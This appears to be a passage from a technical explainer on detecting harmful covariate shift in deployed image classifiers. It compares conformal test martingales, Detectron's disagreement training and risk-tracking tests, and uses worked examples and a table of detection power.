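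Conformal test martingales work this way, betting on how unusual each new score is compared with all the scores so far. In simulations with label shift, Podkopaev and Ramdas found that the martingales' capital did not grow if the shift was already present when monitoring began, because nothing changed afterwards. The martingales also often missed gradual changes, and they responded in much the same way to slow harmless drift and slow harmful drift. Their capital can also fall again once the shifted images become typical. For a camera, a fixed reference set from a period with a clean lens avoids the problems with shifts present from the start and with falling capital, but it cannot show which changes are harmful.

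### Detectron

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) presents Detectron, a method for detecting harmful shift without labels. Detectron trains new classifiers to agree with the original classifier on the training distribution but disagree with it on a window of new images. Disagreement is hard to learn if the new images resemble the training data. It is easier if they lie outside the region where the original classifier generalises, because several classifiers can fit the training data equally well and still give different answers on those images.

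Ordinary training rewards the correct class. On the new images, Detectron instead rewards any class except the one the original classifier $f$ chose. With $N$ classes and new probabilities $\hat y_c$, the loss for one image is

$$\tilde\ell=-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{c\neq f(x)}\log \hat y_c.$$

Suppose the classes are dog, wolf and fox, and $f$ chooses dog. A new classifier that gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. One that gives 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45 has a loss of 0.80, so training favours the second classifier.

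The new classifier must still prioritize fitting the labelled training images over disagreeing on the new ones, or it could disagree simply by becoming worse. Ginsberg and colleagues therefore give each new image a weight of $1/(|Q|+1)$, where $|Q|$ is the number of images in the window, so 50 new images together count for less than one training image. They also stop training early if accuracy on clean validation images drops by more than 5%.

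Detectron trains up to five such classifiers in turn, each on the images where the earlier ones still agree with $f$. Its statistic is the share of the window on which at least one of them disagrees with $f$. To find the normal range, it repeats the procedure on 100 clean samples of the same size and sets the threshold at the value that only 5% of them exceed. A second version compares the entropy of the classifiers' combined predictions instead of counting disagreements.

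The table gives power in percent at a 5% false alarm rate. CIFAR-10.1 is a newly collected set of photographs in CIFAR-10's classes, and Camelyon17 contains tissue images from different hospitals. Each value comes from 100 random windows.

| Test | CIFAR-10.1, 10 images | 20 | 50 | Camelyon17, 10 images | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS on softmax outputs | 7 | 5 | 12 | 16 | 38 | 87 |
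| Relative Mahalanobis | 5 | 3 | 4 | 16 | 40 | 89 |
| Entropy of an ordinary ensemble | 33 | 52 | 68 | 14 | 26 | 82 |
| Detectron, disagreement | 37 | 54 | 83 | 97 | 100 | 96 |
| Detectron, entropy | 35 | 56 | 92 | 97 | 100 | 100 |

Detectron's advantage is largest on Camelyon17 with ten images, where it detects the shift almost every time. On CIFAR-10.1, an ordinary ensemble performs almost as well with small windows, so disagreement training helps less there.

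These results show that Detectron is sensitive, but they don't show whether it ignores harmless shifts. Every shift in the table lowered accuracy, and each was compared only with unshifted data. A direct test would include a shift that leaves accuracy unchanged, such as mild brightening, and measure how often Detectron raises an alarm. The paper's theorem also links disagreement to covariate shift rather than to lost accuracy.

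Some evidence links disagreement to errors. As Ginsberg and colleagues removed the images on which the new classifiers disagreed, accuracy on the rest rose for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, so the original classifier was more likely to be wrong about the disputed images. Still, a classifier can be right about an image even if another classifier can learn to disagree.

Another obstacle is that the test takes far more computation than reading vectors from a single pass. The 100 calibration runs can require up to 500 additional classifiers, although the operator can train them before deployment. Every new window then requires up to five more. Each classifier starts from the deployed model and may need only a few training batches. Too much training ruins the test, because the new classifiers eventually disagree on clean images as well. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (Saragih, Cao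 and Balaji, 2025) applies a generative model of network weights to the same task and reports better results than the closest comparable baseline.

### Tracking errors directly

When some correct labels do arrive, an operator can test for lost accuracy itself. Podkopaev and Ramdas define a shift as harmful if it raises the model's risk, such as its error rate, by more than a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$. They compute an upper confidence bound $\hat U$ on the error rate for reference images and a lower bound $\hat L_t$ on the average error rate in use after $t$ labelled images. The test raises an alarm when

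$$\hat L_t>\hat U+\varepsilon.$$

The lower bound comes from a confidence sequence, which is valid at all times simultaneously, so the operator can check it after every label. If each of the two bounds has a 2.5% chance of ever failing, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

If the upper bound on the reference error is 12.5% and the tolerance is five percentage points, the alarm level is 17.5%. Suppose the model misclassifies 30% of the first 200 labelled images, and the lower bound on its current error is 20%. The test raises an alarm because 20% is above the alarm level. The guarantee holds for any type of shift, even if the distribution keeps changing during the test.

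Averaging over the whole monitoring period can delay the detection of slow faults. If a camera has produced 10,000 labelled images with a 10% error rate and the error rate then jumps to 40%, the overall average needs another 3,333 images to reach 17.5%, even before allowing for uncertainty. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm when any test does. This guarantees an average of at least $1/\delta$ steps before a false alarm, where $\delta$ is each test's false alarm rate. If $\delta$ is 5%, that is only 20 steps, so each test would need a much lower rate.

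*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses the same running risk, with the 2021 method as its benchmark. It aims to shorten the average time to detection as well as limit false alarms.

In tests by Podkopaev and Ramdas, moving handwritten digits sideways looked like the mildest of several changes but did the most damage to a small convolutional network. On CIFAR-10-C, they used a ResNet-32 that returns a set of possible classes and is designed to leave out the correct one for at most 10% of clean images. With a tolerance of five percentage points, only the strongest of three fog levels was consistently harmful. Fog did less harm when they allowed larger sets, so the same fog can be harmful or harmless depending on how the operator uses the model.

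Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) extend risk tracking to unlabelled images in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*. They train a second model to estimate the first model's error and use labelled reference data to choose a threshold that separates large errors from small ones. After deployment, they track the share of inputs whose estimated error is above that threshold. The estimates need not be accurate, as long as they usually rank large errors above small ones. In tests on tabular data, the second model explained less than 30% of the variance in error but still identified 40% to 90% of the large errors.

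Amoukou and colleagues point out that any number correlated with error could replace the estimator, so a drift score would qualify. But the false alarm guarantee requires that inputs with small errors do not exceed the threshold more often in use than in the reference data, and drift can easily break this condition. Suppose a model misclassifies 100 of 1,000 reference images, and 80 images exceed the drift threshold, 64 of them misclassified. Brightening the images then pushes another 60 correctly classified ones over the threshold. The flagged share rises from 8% to 14%, which would exceed an alarm level of 12%, although the error rate is still 10%.

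Fog could also cause confident errors without much drift, as in some of the satellite-image encoders, and the flagged share may then stay at 8% while accuracy falls. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of their condition in realistic settings, but their published tests of the threshold used random forests on housing, credit, health and bicycle-hire data. A drift score would need to be tested separately on labelled corrupted images.

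### Which changes deserve an alarm

The main argument for ignoring harmless shifts, made by Podkopaev and Ramdas, is that unnecessary alarms cause delays and make a model more expensive to run. The distribution of images from an outdoor camera changes every season, and retraining the model each time would waste effort if its accuracy had not changed. Corruptions that cause more drift tend to cause more errors, but the relationship is too loose to turn a drift threshold into an accuracy threshold.

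The main argument against waiting for accuracy to drop is that the model will already have made errors by the time there is strong enough evidence of the drop. Labels may arrive weeks later, and methods that estimate accuracy without labels depend on assumptions that a new corruption can break.

An average error rate can also hide a large loss of accuracy on a small group of images. If fog raises the error rate on distant animals from 10% to 60%, and these make up 5% of the images, the overall error rate rises by only 2.5 points. A test with a tolerance of five points would not be expected to raise an alarm, even though the model now misclassifies most distant animals. Tracking their error rate separately would reveal the problem, but only if someone had defined the group in advance.

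Using both kinds of alarm makes sense because they justify different actions. An alarm for any shift can prompt someone to look at the images and label a random sample from the window. Labeling only the images with the largest drift would not give a good estimate of the error rate for the whole window. If the model normally misclassifies 10% of images, 100 independent labels are enough for a useful check. An alarm set at 16 or more errors has a 4% false alarm rate and detects a rise to 20% about 87% of the time. Repeated checks would need a sequential test.

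The operator should ask for more evidence of harm before a more disruptive response. A repeated drift alarm is reason enough to wipe a lens, even if accuracy hasn't fallen, because wiping it takes little effort. Retraining or withdrawing the model is much more disruptive, and a drift alarm alone rarely justifies it.
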